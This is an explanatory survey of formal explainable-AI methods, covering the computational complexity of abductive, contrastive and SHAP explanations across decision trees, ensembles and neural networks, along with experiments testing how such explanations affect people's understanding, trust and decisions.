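Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input. Four classes matter here.

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial, such as n³, in the input size n.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems where a "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, such as whether some choice of true and false for its variables satisfies a logical formula (the satisfiability problem, SAT).
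- Σ₂ᵖ contains the yes-or-no problems that would be in NP if the algorithm checking the proof could get instant answers to NP questions.
- #P contains counting problems, such as how many choices of true and false satisfy a formula.

A problem is hard for a class if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. If P and NP differ, which nobody has proved, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

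*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proved several of the results below for decision trees and neural networks. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) surveys most of the others. NP^PP in the table is like Σ₂ᵖ, except that the instant answers are about whether most inputs have some property. The last row assumes independent features.

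| Task | Decision tree | Tree ensemble | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subset-minimal abductive explanation | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A smallest abductive explanation | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| A smallest contrastive explanation | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| One subset-minimal probabilistic abductive explanation | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A smallest probabilistic abductive explanation | NP-hard | NP^PP-hard | NP^PP-hard |
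| Exact SHAP scores | polynomial | polynomial for the total score, #P-hard for the decision | #P-hard |

The lender's rule shows why the tasks differ for a decision tree. Suppose the tree tests for a guarantor (C) first and approves everyone who has one. It then tests income (A), rejecting anyone whose income is low, and finally debt (B), rejecting anyone whose debt is high. Two of its leaves, or end points, are rejections. The applicant with all three advantages would reach the low-income leaf if she lost her guarantor and her high income, {A, C}, and the high-debt leaf if she lost her guarantor and her low debt, {B, C}. These two sets are her contrastive explanations, and a program can find the smallest one in any tree by checking each leaf.

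An abductive explanation has to contain at least one feature from each of these sets. The deletion algorithm finds a subset-minimal explanation quickly, because each check takes one pass through the leaves. Finding a smallest explanation requires choosing as few features as possible while still including one from every set. Barceló and colleagues proved that this is NP-complete even for the collections of sets that come from trees.

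### Turning a formula into a loan decision

For a neural network, even checking whether one set of features guarantees the prediction is hard. The proof translates SAT into a question about explanations. It starts with any formula φ made of clauses joined by "and", where each clause is a list of conditions joined by "or". It then constructs a model whose features are the variables of φ and one extra feature, s. The model approves if s = 1 and φ is false.

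A ReLU network not much bigger than the formula can compute this. Each condition has the value 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. For each clause, 1 − ReLU(1 − the sum of its conditions) is 1 if at least one condition holds and 0 otherwise. ReLU(the sum of the clause values − m + 1) is then 1 if all m clauses hold and 0 otherwise, which is the value of φ. Finally, the network outputs ReLU(s − φ).

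We now explain the instance with s = 1 and every other feature 0. If these zeros satisfy φ, we already know φ is satisfiable. Otherwise the model approves, and there are two possibilities.

- If nothing satisfies φ, then s = 1 guarantees approval, and {s} is the only abductive explanation.
- If something does satisfy φ, those values together with s = 1 lead to a rejection, so {s} is not enough and every abductive explanation contains another feature.

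A polynomial-time algorithm for finding an abductive explanation could therefore solve SAT by checking whether the explanation is {s}. A forest of decision trees can represent the same model. It needs one small tree for each of the m clauses, which votes for approval if s = 1 and the clause is false, and m − 1 trees that always vote for approval, so that one vote from a clause tree makes a majority. This is why tree ensembles are in the hard column although a single tree is not.

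### Why exact SHAP scores are a counting problem

SHAP scores are hard to compute because they satisfy completeness, which means that they add up to the prediction minus the average output. Anyone who has the exact scores can therefore work out the average. If the n features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the output is also 0 or 1, multiplying the average by 2ⁿ gives the number of inputs for which the model outputs 1. Barceló and colleagues proved that counting these inputs is #P-complete for neural networks, and even for perceptrons, which output 1 if a weighted sum of the features reaches a threshold.

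Counting is easy for a decision tree. In the lender's tree, four inputs reach the guarantor's leaf and one reaches the other approving leaf, which gives the 5 out of 8 from before. SHAP scores are also easy to compute, because each leaf can be scored directly and, by additivity, a tree's scores are the sum of its leaves' scores. Likewise, the scores for an ensemble's total are the sum of its trees' scores. But additivity doesn't apply to a decision made by comparing that total with a threshold. A perceptron is an ensemble that decides this way, with one tiny tree per feature. Fast, exact SHAP scores for an ensemble therefore explain its total and not its decision.

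Sampling is a reasonable solution to this problem for averages. About 18,500 random inputs are enough to estimate the average of an output between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many features the model has. A sample of that size cannot establish an abductive explanation, because a single exception among 2¹⁰⁰ inputs breaks the guarantee.

### Are trees really more interpretable than networks?

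Barceló and colleagues used such results to test the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. They count one type of model as more interpretable than another for a given question if answering it falls in an easier complexity class. Their three main questions are all easier for trees than for networks: finding the smallest change that alters a prediction, finding the smallest abductive explanation, and counting the approved inputs. The first two are also easier for perceptrons than for networks, but counting is in the same complexity class for both. Neither trees nor perceptrons are more interpretable overall, since a smallest abductive explanation is easy to find for a perceptron and hard for a tree, while counting is easy for a tree and hard for a perceptron.

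This supports the belief only as a claim about how hard it is to compute an explanation. It doesn't address Lipton's point that a person may find a very deep tree harder to follow than a compact network. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their notion of interpretability is the right one.

Reading the tree directly isn't always a good substitute for computing an explanation, either. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) notes that paths in a tree can include superfluous conditions. Suppose the lender's tree tests income, then debt, then the guarantor. For an applicant with a high income, high debt and a guarantor, the path lists all three facts, although the guarantor alone is enough for approval. An applicant who read the path might think her high debt had helped.

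### Explaining the whole model can be easier

Allowing a few exceptions makes explanations shorter but harder to find. Finding even a subset-minimal explanation that holds with probability at least δ is NP-hard for a decision tree. Bassan and colleagues credit this result to *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022). The deletion algorithm fails because, as with the lender's rule, fixing another feature can lower the probability.

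Bassan and colleagues proved that this problem disappears when one explains the whole model. Their global value function asks how often two random applicants who match on the features in S get the same decision. In symbols, with x and z drawn from the same distribution, it is

v(S) = Eₓ[ P( f(z) = f(x), given that z matches x on S ) ].

For the lender's rule with fair coins, the values are as follows.

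| Features on which the applicants match | Chance of the same decision |
|---|---|
| none | 17/32 |
| debt | 18/32 |
| income and debt | 20/32 |
| guarantor | 26/32 |
| guarantor and debt | 28/32 |
| all three | 1 |

Matching on more features never lowers the average agreement. If the lender approves a share p of a group, two random members get the same decision with probability p² + (1 − p)². This function is convex, so splitting the group into subgroups can't reduce the average agreement. But a local explanation concerns only the applicant's subgroup, where agreement may well be lower.

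With independent features, the global function is also supermodular, which means that a feature adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller one. Income adds 1/32 when nothing else is known, 2/32 when the guarantor is known and 4/32 when both the guarantor and debt are known. The corresponding function for contrastive explanations is submodular, so a feature adds at most as much to a larger set as to a smaller one. The local functions are not monotone, supermodular or submodular.

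These properties make some global explanations tractable. Because the global function never falls, the deletion algorithm finds a subset-minimal global explanation in polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. It does so for any model, including a neural network, if a fixed dataset supplies the probabilities. The local versions stay NP-hard in both settings. A smallest global explanation is harder, but a greedy algorithm that adds the most useful feature at each step comes within a known factor of the smallest size. For contrastive explanations, this factor grows only with the logarithm of the number of records. For local explanations, no polynomial algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP, even with a single record. (The greedy results assume independent features, which real records seldom have.)

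A bank's auditor might want a global explanation, but an applicant usually needs a local one. With a threshold of 0.8, whether an applicant has a guarantor is enough to explain the lender's rule, because the average agreement is 26/32, or about 0.81. But the explanation is poor for applicants without a guarantor, who are the most likely to ask for one, because two random people in that group get the same decision only 10/16 of the time.

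### The refuted hypothesis

In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) noted that week on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three conditions per clause, needs time exponential in the number of variables n. The new algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps, according to Aaronson (2026). This still grows faster than any polynomial, and with a million variables, dividing by √log n makes the exponent only about 4 times smaller.

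The hardness results in the table still hold, because none of them depends on the hypothesis. Any more precise bound that assumed it is no longer supported. For example, combining the hypothesis with the loan construction would have shown that finding an abductive explanation for a neural network takes time exponential in the number of features. That may still be true, but proving it requires a new argument.

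### How far exact methods get

A worst-case result doesn't determine how long a solver takes on a particular model. Solvers do well on ensembles of decision trees partly because the problem has a convenient form. A boosted-tree prediction can change only if another class can reach a higher total score, so the solver searches for the combination of leaves that gives the rival class its largest lead. MaxSAT solvers, which maximize the total weight of the constraints they satisfy, are designed for this kind of search. Marques-Silva credits them with making fairly complex ensembles explainable.

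The ensembles that Ignatiev and colleagues explained had 50 trees per class, each three or four levels deep. Their neural networks had two hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, or about 600 weights for a typical dataset in the study. An ordinary image classifier such as ResNet50 has about 25 million. Solvers are limited to small networks, and even for these the abductive explanations were long, averaging about 20 of 27 features. According to Marques-Silva, the computation of plain abductive explanations for neural networks has not observably improved since the first experiments in 2019.

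Listing every explanation takes much longer than finding one. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) compares a solver that uses answer set programming (ASP), a logic language for search problems, with PyXAI, a SAT-based tool. The ASP solver always finished within the time limit on single decision trees. On random forests it was competitive at finding one explanation, but it listed all the contrastive explanations in time in only 6.4% of cases, compared with 42.6% for PyXAI. Checking whether a feature is relevant doesn't always require the full list. For random forests, Marques-Silva reports that starting with a simplified version of the relevance problem and refining it as needed is orders of magnitude faster than giving a solver the full problem at once.

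### Guarantees that hold only nearby

For larger networks, researchers have weakened the guarantee in several ways. One is to require the prediction to stay the same only for inputs within some distance ε of the instance. VeriX, a tool that Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett published in 2023, uses the deletion algorithm to find explanations with this weaker guarantee for image classifiers. Its oracle is a robustness verifier, a program built to prove that small changes to an input can't alter a network's output.

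The choice of distance strongly affects the explanation. Suppose a lender scores income and savings from 0 to 1 and approves an applicant if the two scores add up to at least 1. One applicant scores 0.9 for income and 0.8 for savings.

| How far each free feature may move | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|
| anywhere from 0 to 1 | {income, savings} |
| up to 0.5 | {income} and {savings} |
| up to 0.3 | the empty set |

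At a distance of 0.3, even the worst case, 0.6 + 0.5, leads to approval. The prediction is therefore robust and the explanation is empty, so the applicant learns nothing about why she got the loan. Similarly, an explanation that names some pixels of a photograph identifies where small changes could matter, which may differ from what makes the network recognise the object.

### Networks that output their own reasons

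In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) train a network to output a set of features along with each prediction. During training, the network processes each input once as given, then again with the features in that set kept and the rest changed. The training penalises the network if its prediction changes or if the set is large.

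To test a set of features, one can change the features outside it, for example by setting them to a fixed baseline, drawing them at random, or searching for the small changes most likely to alter the prediction. Checking a set against a baseline takes only one run of the model, but finding a smallest set is NP-complete even then. In the baseline and random versions, it is also NP-hard to guarantee a set within a factor of n^(1−c) of the smallest size, for any c > 0, where n is the number of features.

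A trained network avoids this search, so it produces explanations with almost no extra computation. The table compares it, on ImageNet photographs, with three methods that explain an ordinary network after training. The last column gives the share of explanations that withstood an attack in which a program slightly changed the features outside the explanation to try to alter the prediction.

| Method | Share of the input kept | Seconds | Survived the attack |
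|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 20.29% | 118.6 | 88.94% |
| SIS (sufficient input subsets) | 0.15% | 262.4 | 77.32% |
| Gradient search | 78.97% | 266.5 | 90.92% |
| Trained to explain itself | 0.46% | about 0.0001 | 80.88% |

The faster method gives no guarantee. The attack found a counterexample to 19% of the trained network's explanations, and the rest aren't proven because a better attack might succeed against them. On the MNIST digits, 99.28% survived. The training also takes about twice as much computation. It raised the network's accuracy by 0.15 points on MNIST but lowered it by 1.96 points on CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs) and by 4.7 on ImageNet.

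The trained network is a different model from the one the other methods explained, so the comparison isn't only between explanation methods. On MNIST with random changes, its explanations kept only 0.65% of the image, or about five of 784 pixels. A person could hardly recognise a digit from five pixels. The network may have learned to use a few particular pixels as a code for each digit, in which case the explanation is correct for this network but wouldn't be for one trained in the usual way.

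Bassan, Eliav and Gur also tried their method on BERT, a language model from 2018, fine-tuned to classify texts. For film reviews, keeping 29% of the words preserved the prediction in 98% of cases when a mask token replaced the others. When random words replaced the others, the network kept half the words and the prediction stayed the same in 96% of cases. Accuracy fell by less than one point. Anchors timed out after ten minutes on a fifth of the reviews. An explanation that keeps half of a review is long, and these figures also come from tests rather than proofs.

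### Explanations made of concepts

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) explains predictions using concepts such as "harbour" or "forest" instead of pixels. The method represents each concept as a direction in the network's internal activations, derived from a description in words using CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. It treats a concept as absent by removing its direction from the activations. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction no matter which other concepts are removed.

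With 150 to 300 concepts, there are too many combinations to check. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. Under this assumption, a set of concepts can be checked with one run of the network in which all other concepts are erased, because that is the worst case. They support the assumption with experiments, not a proof, and it can fail. If "harbour" alone makes a network predict a ship, but restoring "industrial" makes it predict a truck, then {harbour} passes the check without guaranteeing the prediction.

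The experiments covered three image classifiers, CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19, with a limit of ten hours per run. For ResNet18's correctly classified cars, one combination of methods found an average of 548 abductive and 1,602 contrastive explanations per image. But a few short explanations recurred, and in most groups of images, ten or fewer explanations covered every image. Some explanations were odd. For example, one explanation of why CLIP recognised satellite photographs of annual crops was the single concept "fairy", and another was "coal".

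Such results might reveal a flaw in the classifier or in the explanation. The concept directions are approximate, and different methods of erasing them gave different explanations. One method often changed VGG19's prediction before it had erased any concept, so Canizales and colleagues stopped using it for that network. Their explanations use a vocabulary that people understand, but the guarantee now covers only erasures in the network's activations instead of every possible image.

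Canizales and colleagues leave large language models to future work. A classifier gives one of a few answers, but a language model generates a sequence of words, each of which depends on the earlier ones. The researchers therefore expect explanations for language models to need a temporal element.

### Checking a sample instead of the model

The sample-based approach checks a set of features only against recorded inputs and predictions. With a fixed dataset, the deletion algorithm takes one pass through the records per feature, so it finds a subset-minimal explanation in polynomial time. Finding a smallest explanation is still hard, and Marques-Silva describes using SAT solvers to do it.

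The saving is large because the sample leaves out almost all possible inputs. With 30 yes-or-no features, 10,000 records cover at most one possible input in 100,000. Two explanations that hold in the sample can contradict each other on an input outside it, as in the antelope and crow example. Adding records reduces the risk of a false guarantee, but removing it takes a proof or a sample that covers every input that could occur.

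### Errors in the explainers

Even a plain abductive explanation can lack the properties it is supposed to guarantee if the program that computes it is faulty. In 2025, Xuanxiang Huang, Yacine Izza, Alexey Ignatiev and João Marques-Silva tested PyXAI and reported that some of its explanations didn't guarantee the prediction and that many more weren't subset-minimal.

In *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”*, PyXAI's developers acknowledge one bug, which they fixed. When equal numbers of trees in a random forest voted for and against a class, PyXAI broke the tie incorrectly, which sometimes produced false explanations. The developers attribute the other discrepancies to a difference in definitions, because PyXAI builds explanations from the conditions in the trees rather than the instance's exact values.

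PyXAI's developers give the example of a model that approves a medication for patients who are over 5 and either no older than 30 or unvaccinated. For an unvaccinated patient aged 25, the usual definition gives one abductive explanation, that the age is 25. PyXAI gives two: the patient is over 5 and no older than 30, or the patient is over 5 and unvaccinated. The second counts as an error under the usual definition because age alone is enough, but PyXAI's explanations are more informative for a doctor, who can compare them with medical rules about children. The developers add that two of the reported errors disappear when PyXAI uses its domain theory, a set of constraints such as "anyone over 30 is also over 5". Without these constraints, a solver may treat the two conditions as unrelated and include patients who can't exist.

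The developers are right that a program isn't incorrect for failing to meet a definition it wasn't using. But the dispute shows a practical problem for users, since two tools can both offer "abductive explanations" under different definitions. Nobody disputes the tie-breaking bug, which went unnoticed in a tool whose main attraction is its guarantees.

Marques-Silva mentions some work on certifying explainers, which would let users check each explanation without trusting the whole program. In principle, a certificate needs two parts. To show that the features guarantee the prediction, the solver can write out a proof that no counterexample exists, which a much simpler program then checks. To show that no feature can be dropped, the certificate can give, for each feature, one input that gets a different prediction when that feature is free to vary, and anyone can confirm these by running the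 model. However, the proof is about the constraints that represent the model, so an explanation with a valid certificate can still be wrong if those constraints handle ties differently from the model itself.

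## Experiments that test explanations on people

Even when a certificate shows that an explanation is correct, it takes an experiment to find out whether the explanation helps readers. Such experiments are uncommon. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 7% of the papers that proposed a way to generate counterfactual explanations had tested it on users.

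### What researchers measure

Suppose a loan officer sees each applicant's details, the model's prediction and an explanation. Researchers might measure any of the following:

- forward simulation: how well she predicts what the model will decide about new applicants
- decision accuracy: how often her own decisions are right, for example because the people she approves repay their loans
- reliance: how often she goes along with the model
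- confidence: how sure she says she is of her decisions
- clarity: how easy she says the explanation is to understand

These measures can move in different directions. An officer who understands a bad model perfectly will do well on forward simulation, but she will make bad decisions if she follows the model. Relying more on the model helps when it is right but does harm when it is wrong. Forward simulation matches the axiomatic and logical definitions most closely, because they concern only the function the model computes. Decision accuracy also depends on how good the model is and how much the officer already knows about lending.

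### Making explanations less correct on purpose

To test whether an explanation's correctness matters, researchers have to vary only its correctness. In some earlier experiments, people given a plainly wrong explanation did worse than people given a correct one, for example when identifying birds. But they could often judge the answer for themselves, and their results also depended on how much they trusted the AI. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* avoided both problems by asking people to predict the outputs of an invented classifier of abstract curves.

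The 200 participants saw curves made of random ups and downs, to which the researchers had added either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) covering 15% of the curve. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to spot by eye. A heatmap highlighted the stretch that determined the class, without revealing the class. Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback and then 20 without. Each person saw explanations at one of four levels of correctness. To lower it, the researchers slid the highlighted area sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right stretch.

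| Correctness | Average share of correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. People did significantly worse with explanations that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

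The researchers see signs of a threshold because accuracy fell no further between 70% and 55%. But at 70% the average was already within five points of guessing, so a steady decline that stops once people are guessing would produce much the same numbers.

Even fully correct explanations helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 got at least 80% of their predictions right, while many of the others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern that the classifier used. The heatmap showed people where to look, but they still had to work out which pattern mattered. Similarly, an attribution can give income a high score without specifying the rule that connects income to approval.

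People were also poor judges of their own understanding, so a satisfaction survey would have missed much of the harm done by incorrect explanations. In the 70% group, 40% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% in the 55% group and 59% in the group with fully correct explanations. People's ratings of their understanding correlated with their performance only when the explanations were fully correct, and even then the correlations were modest (0.28 to 0.43).

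This experiment gives the clearest evidence that a formal property of explanations affects understanding, but it tested only one simple rule and one kind of error. Every group got an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a 70% correct heatmap is useless or worse than no explanation.

### Reading too much into a correct explanation

People can also draw false conclusions from an explanation that contains no errors. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this on 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The explanations concerned models that predict the risk of a disease, all of them logistic regressions or decision trees, which are simple enough for anyone to check that an explanation matches the model.

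Each participant saw four types of explanation and judged two statements about each. The explanation gave enough information to tell whether one statement was true or false. For the other, the right answer was "cannot infer from the explanation".

| Explanation | Right about what it shows | Conclusion it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Overall importance of each feature | 68% | how a feature affects this person's risk |
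| Map of predictions as two features vary | 85% | that these two features matter most |
| Counterfactual | 53% | that the features it changes matter most |
| The model itself | 50% | what several features do in combination |

Only 39% recognised that the counterfactual didn't support the conclusion in the last column, and the percentage was lower for the other three explanations. Guessing among the three possible answers would give 33%. One counterfactual stated that a patient would have been at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index of 30. Other changes might have the same effect, and the counterfactual doesn't show which features matter most.

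People who drew a conclusion that the explanations didn't support were more confident than those who realised they couldn't tell. When the explanations did settle whether a statement was true, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered incorrectly.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations which are easy to understand are also the most misleading. This conclusion is less certain than the individual results because it rests on four types of explanation, each with its own statements, and some statements may have been harder than others. The trade-off also did not appear among participants, as those who did well on what the explanations showed did about as well as everyone else on what the explanations left open.

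The importance scores in this experiment described whole models and were not Shapley values. Still, one of the unsupported statements was that raising a patient's body mass index and insulin would raise her predicted risk. This is close to the inference that Bilodeau and colleagues proved unreliable for SHAP and integrated gradients. Their theorem matters in practice because many users seem to try to read the effect of a change from a score. Xuan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chromik and co-authors in which people made the opposite mistake and took scores for one prediction as a guide to the whole model.

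### Eight versions of the Shapley value

The Shapley axioms leave the choice of value function open. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this choice matters to users by comparing eight versions of the Shapley value against giving no explanation. Thirty-seven people made 3,735 decisions about whether cases such as card payments, loan applications and pregnancies were risky. With each version, participants saw the model's score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, and short sentences generated from those values, so the explanations differed only in the version used.

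The table gives odds ratios. For confidence and accuracy, a number above 1 means higher odds than with no explanation. For clarity, it means higher odds than the average across the eight versions.

| How absent features get their values | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Baseline of averages | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniformly at random | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
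| Marginal, drawn jointly | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Marginal, drawn separately | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| From counterfactuals | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| From cases with a chosen range of outputs | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

No version significantly changed accuracy, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. The best result was 1.19, and its reported standard error implies a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.7. For someone who would be right 80% of the time without an explanation, that interval corresponds to being right about 77% to 87% of the time with one.

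Confidence rose most with the conditional version, the counterfactual version and the baseline of averages. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Higher confidence without higher accuracy supports this concern, but they don't report how often people followed the model when it was wrong, which would be a more direct test.

The added confidence is also worrying because the two versions that raised it most were the ones that most often put the wrong feature first, even by their own definitions. To produce explanations within milliseconds, the researchers trained neural networks to estimate the Shapley values, then compared the estimates with slower, more accurate calculations. The networks picked the right top feature in 80% to 90% of cases for six of the versions, but in only 63% for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual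 one.

### Do the standard metrics predict any of this?

Developers usually test attributions without involving people, for example by deleting the highest-scoring features. In the experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, the baseline of zeros did best on this deletion test, yet people found its explanations the most confusing. The version based on a chosen range of outputs did best on three other metrics, including sparsity (how concentrated the scores are on a few features), but people found it confusing too.

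The researchers also compared metrics with ratings case by case and found that no metric was associated with higher clarity or confidence. Sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence, although many people assume that explanations with fewer features are easier to use.

They conclude that the metrics fail to predict how useful an explanation is to people. But they tested only whether the metrics predict self-reported clarity and confidence. In the experiment with the curves, such reports were a poor guide to understanding, so a metric could fail to predict how clear an explanation seems and still predict how much people learn from it.

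Experiments with images have tested this more directly. As *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* recounts, Colin and co-authors used several attribution methods to teach people about image classifiers, then asked them to predict the classifiers' outputs. They found no clear link between the methods' correctness scores and how well people predicted. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that correctness matters, because existing methods often have similar scores, and their pictures also differ in complexity and in how much they highlight, which could hide a real effect. In the experiment with the curves, correctness fell in steps of 15 points and nothing else changed.

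The sample and datasets limit how far the results on Shapley values apply. Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and only one of the five datasets concerned fraud. Two thirds of the participants already knew about Shapley values, so ordinary loan applicants might find the charts harder to read.

### Rules, scores and counterfactuals for loan decisions

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared attributions with other kinds of explanation. They asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications, after eight more for practice. One group had no help. Another saw a random forest's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy of 83%. The other four groups saw all this and an explanation as well, which was one of the following:

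- three similar applicants and the AI's predictions for them
- SHAP scores
- a rule generated by Anchors
- three counterfactuals

The Anchors program looks for an if-then rule, with conditions on a few features, that predicts the model's output with at least a chosen precision. Cau and Spano set the minimum at 95% and showed participants each rule's precision.

The researchers expected SHAP scores to lead to the most accurate decisions. The result had a p-value of 0.035, above the 0.01 threshold they had set because they were testing several hypotheses. The p-value for counterfactuals was 0.015, also above the threshold, and the rules showed no effect. Twelve participants called the rules useful and easy to understand, while another twelve found them hard to understand and felt that the reasoning behind them was missing. A logical guarantee that a rule always holds wouldn't supply that reasoning,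 because the rule could still seem arbitrary.

According to the paper's abstract, counterfactuals improved accuracy, but this result comes from a later analysis in which Cau and Spano separated the applications the AI got right from those it got wrong. On the log-odds scale, counterfactuals had an effect of 0.87, with an adjustment of −0.84 when the AI was right. If wrong predictions were the reference case, as these labels suggest, counterfactuals helped people when the AI was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right. That would be valuable, because people review a model's decisions to catch its mistakes. But the AI was wrong about only three of the eight applications, and everyone saw the same eight, so the finding depends on those three. Participants also rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than SHAP scores.

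The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect than any explanation. When the AI stated high confidence, people's odds of agreeing with it were about 3.4 times as large.

### A comparison that favours attributions

Anchors did worst in an experiment in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025). Each of 438 people saw seven decisions by a loan-recommendation model that was biased in favour of men, with the decisions explained in one of six displays.

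| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP, waterfall chart | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP, force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 (a table of scores) | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris paribus (graphs of one feature at a time) | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The comprehension questions were about what the model would decide, which feature had the most influence, and which features pushed the decision towards yes or no. An attribution displays the information needed for the last two, and a rule doesn't. If the researchers had asked which facts about an applicant were enough for approval, Anchors might have come first. The table also doesn't show that LIME explains models better than SHAP, because the researchers gave the displays the same feature order and contributions, taken from SHAP, to compare only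 the designs.

Participants who understood the model better tended to trust it less (correlation −0.28). The researchers traced this to the model's bias, which people who understood the model were more likely to notice. In follow-up experiments, trust increased when the model was made fairer, but also when a design change made the bias less noticeable without reducing it. Anyone who judges explanations by how much trust they create would count that design change as an improvement.

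### Ranges instead of single values

Logical explanations are often more informative when they cover a range of values, and the same may be true of counterfactuals. Röber and colleagues compared point counterfactuals, which give one alternative value for each feature to be changed, with interval counterfactuals, which give a lower and an upper bound. Their 236 participants estimated house prices with help from a random forest. Each participant received either no explanation, SHAP scores, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals.

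In the first 20 trials, people saw the AI's prediction and estimated the true price. The interval group came significantly closer than the group without explanations. In the next 20, people saw only the details of the house and estimated both its price and the AI's prediction. The groups didn't differ significantly on either. In the last 30, people chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or do it themselves. The interval group chose the AI more often than the group without explanations, except when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

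These results don't establish that interval explanations are superior or that they improve understanding of the model, though Röber and colleagues describe them as clear evidence of both. The differences between the types of explanation were not significant, and the estimated benefit of intervals in the first part was only slightly larger than that of points (0.164 against 0.123 on a standardised scale). Predicting the model's output was the only direct test of whether people understood it, and intervals didn't help with that.

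A simpler explanation is that the intervals may have made people more willing to follow the AI. The AI tended to estimate prices better than the participants did, so anyone who stayed closer to its prediction would have made smaller errors. That alone could account for both of the interval group's advantages. If the AI had been less accurate than the participants, the same willingness to follow it would have increased their errors.

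### Shorter explanations

An abductive explanation contains no unnecessary features, and its supporters assume that this makes it easier to use. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) come close to testing this assumption in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*. They wrote small logic programs that classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti by six attributes, and gave people explanations based on the programs' own rules. Participants saw two examples of each kind of plant or fungus with explanations, then classified six new ones without help.

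In one of their example programs, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water, and has a head larger than its leaves. A flower needs water if it grows in water or in mud. For a flower growing in water, the full explanation lists the spiky leaves, the habitat and the large head. The researchers simplified such explanations in two ways.

- Removal leaves out details that make no difference among the specimens in question. If every flower has spiky leaves, the explanation doesn't mention them.
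- Clustering merges values that have the same effect, so "grows in water" becomes "grows in water or mud".

Some participants got the full explanations, and others got explanations with removal, clustering or both. Removal made people significantly faster, and clustering made them significantly more accurate.

The removal result is the best evidence here that minimality helps by itself, since the full and shortened explanations differ only in the omitted details. But the result concerns minimality under constraints. Spiky leaves are necessary for a scent when all conceivable flowers are considered, so an ordinary abductive explanation would include them. The shortened explanation can omit them only because of the constraint that every flower has them. A reader of the shortened explanation who later met a flower with smooth leaves would misjudge whether it had a scent.

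Clustering probably helped for a different reason. Someone who reads that a flower has a scent because it grows in water can't know that growing in mud would have the same effect. The clustered explanation covers both cases, so it contains more information about the rule even though it looks simpler. This supports the argument by PyXAI's developers that a condition such as "no older than 30" is more useful to a doctor than the patient's exact age.

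### Do explanations improve decisions overall?

The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 33 studies in which people did classification tasks. On average, people who saw an AI's prediction and an explanation performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help. Most of that gain came from the prediction, since adding an explanation improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations over the prediction alone. If performance is normally distributed, the average person with an explanation did better than about 54% of those who saw only the prediction.

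| Explanation and prediction, compared with prediction alone | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
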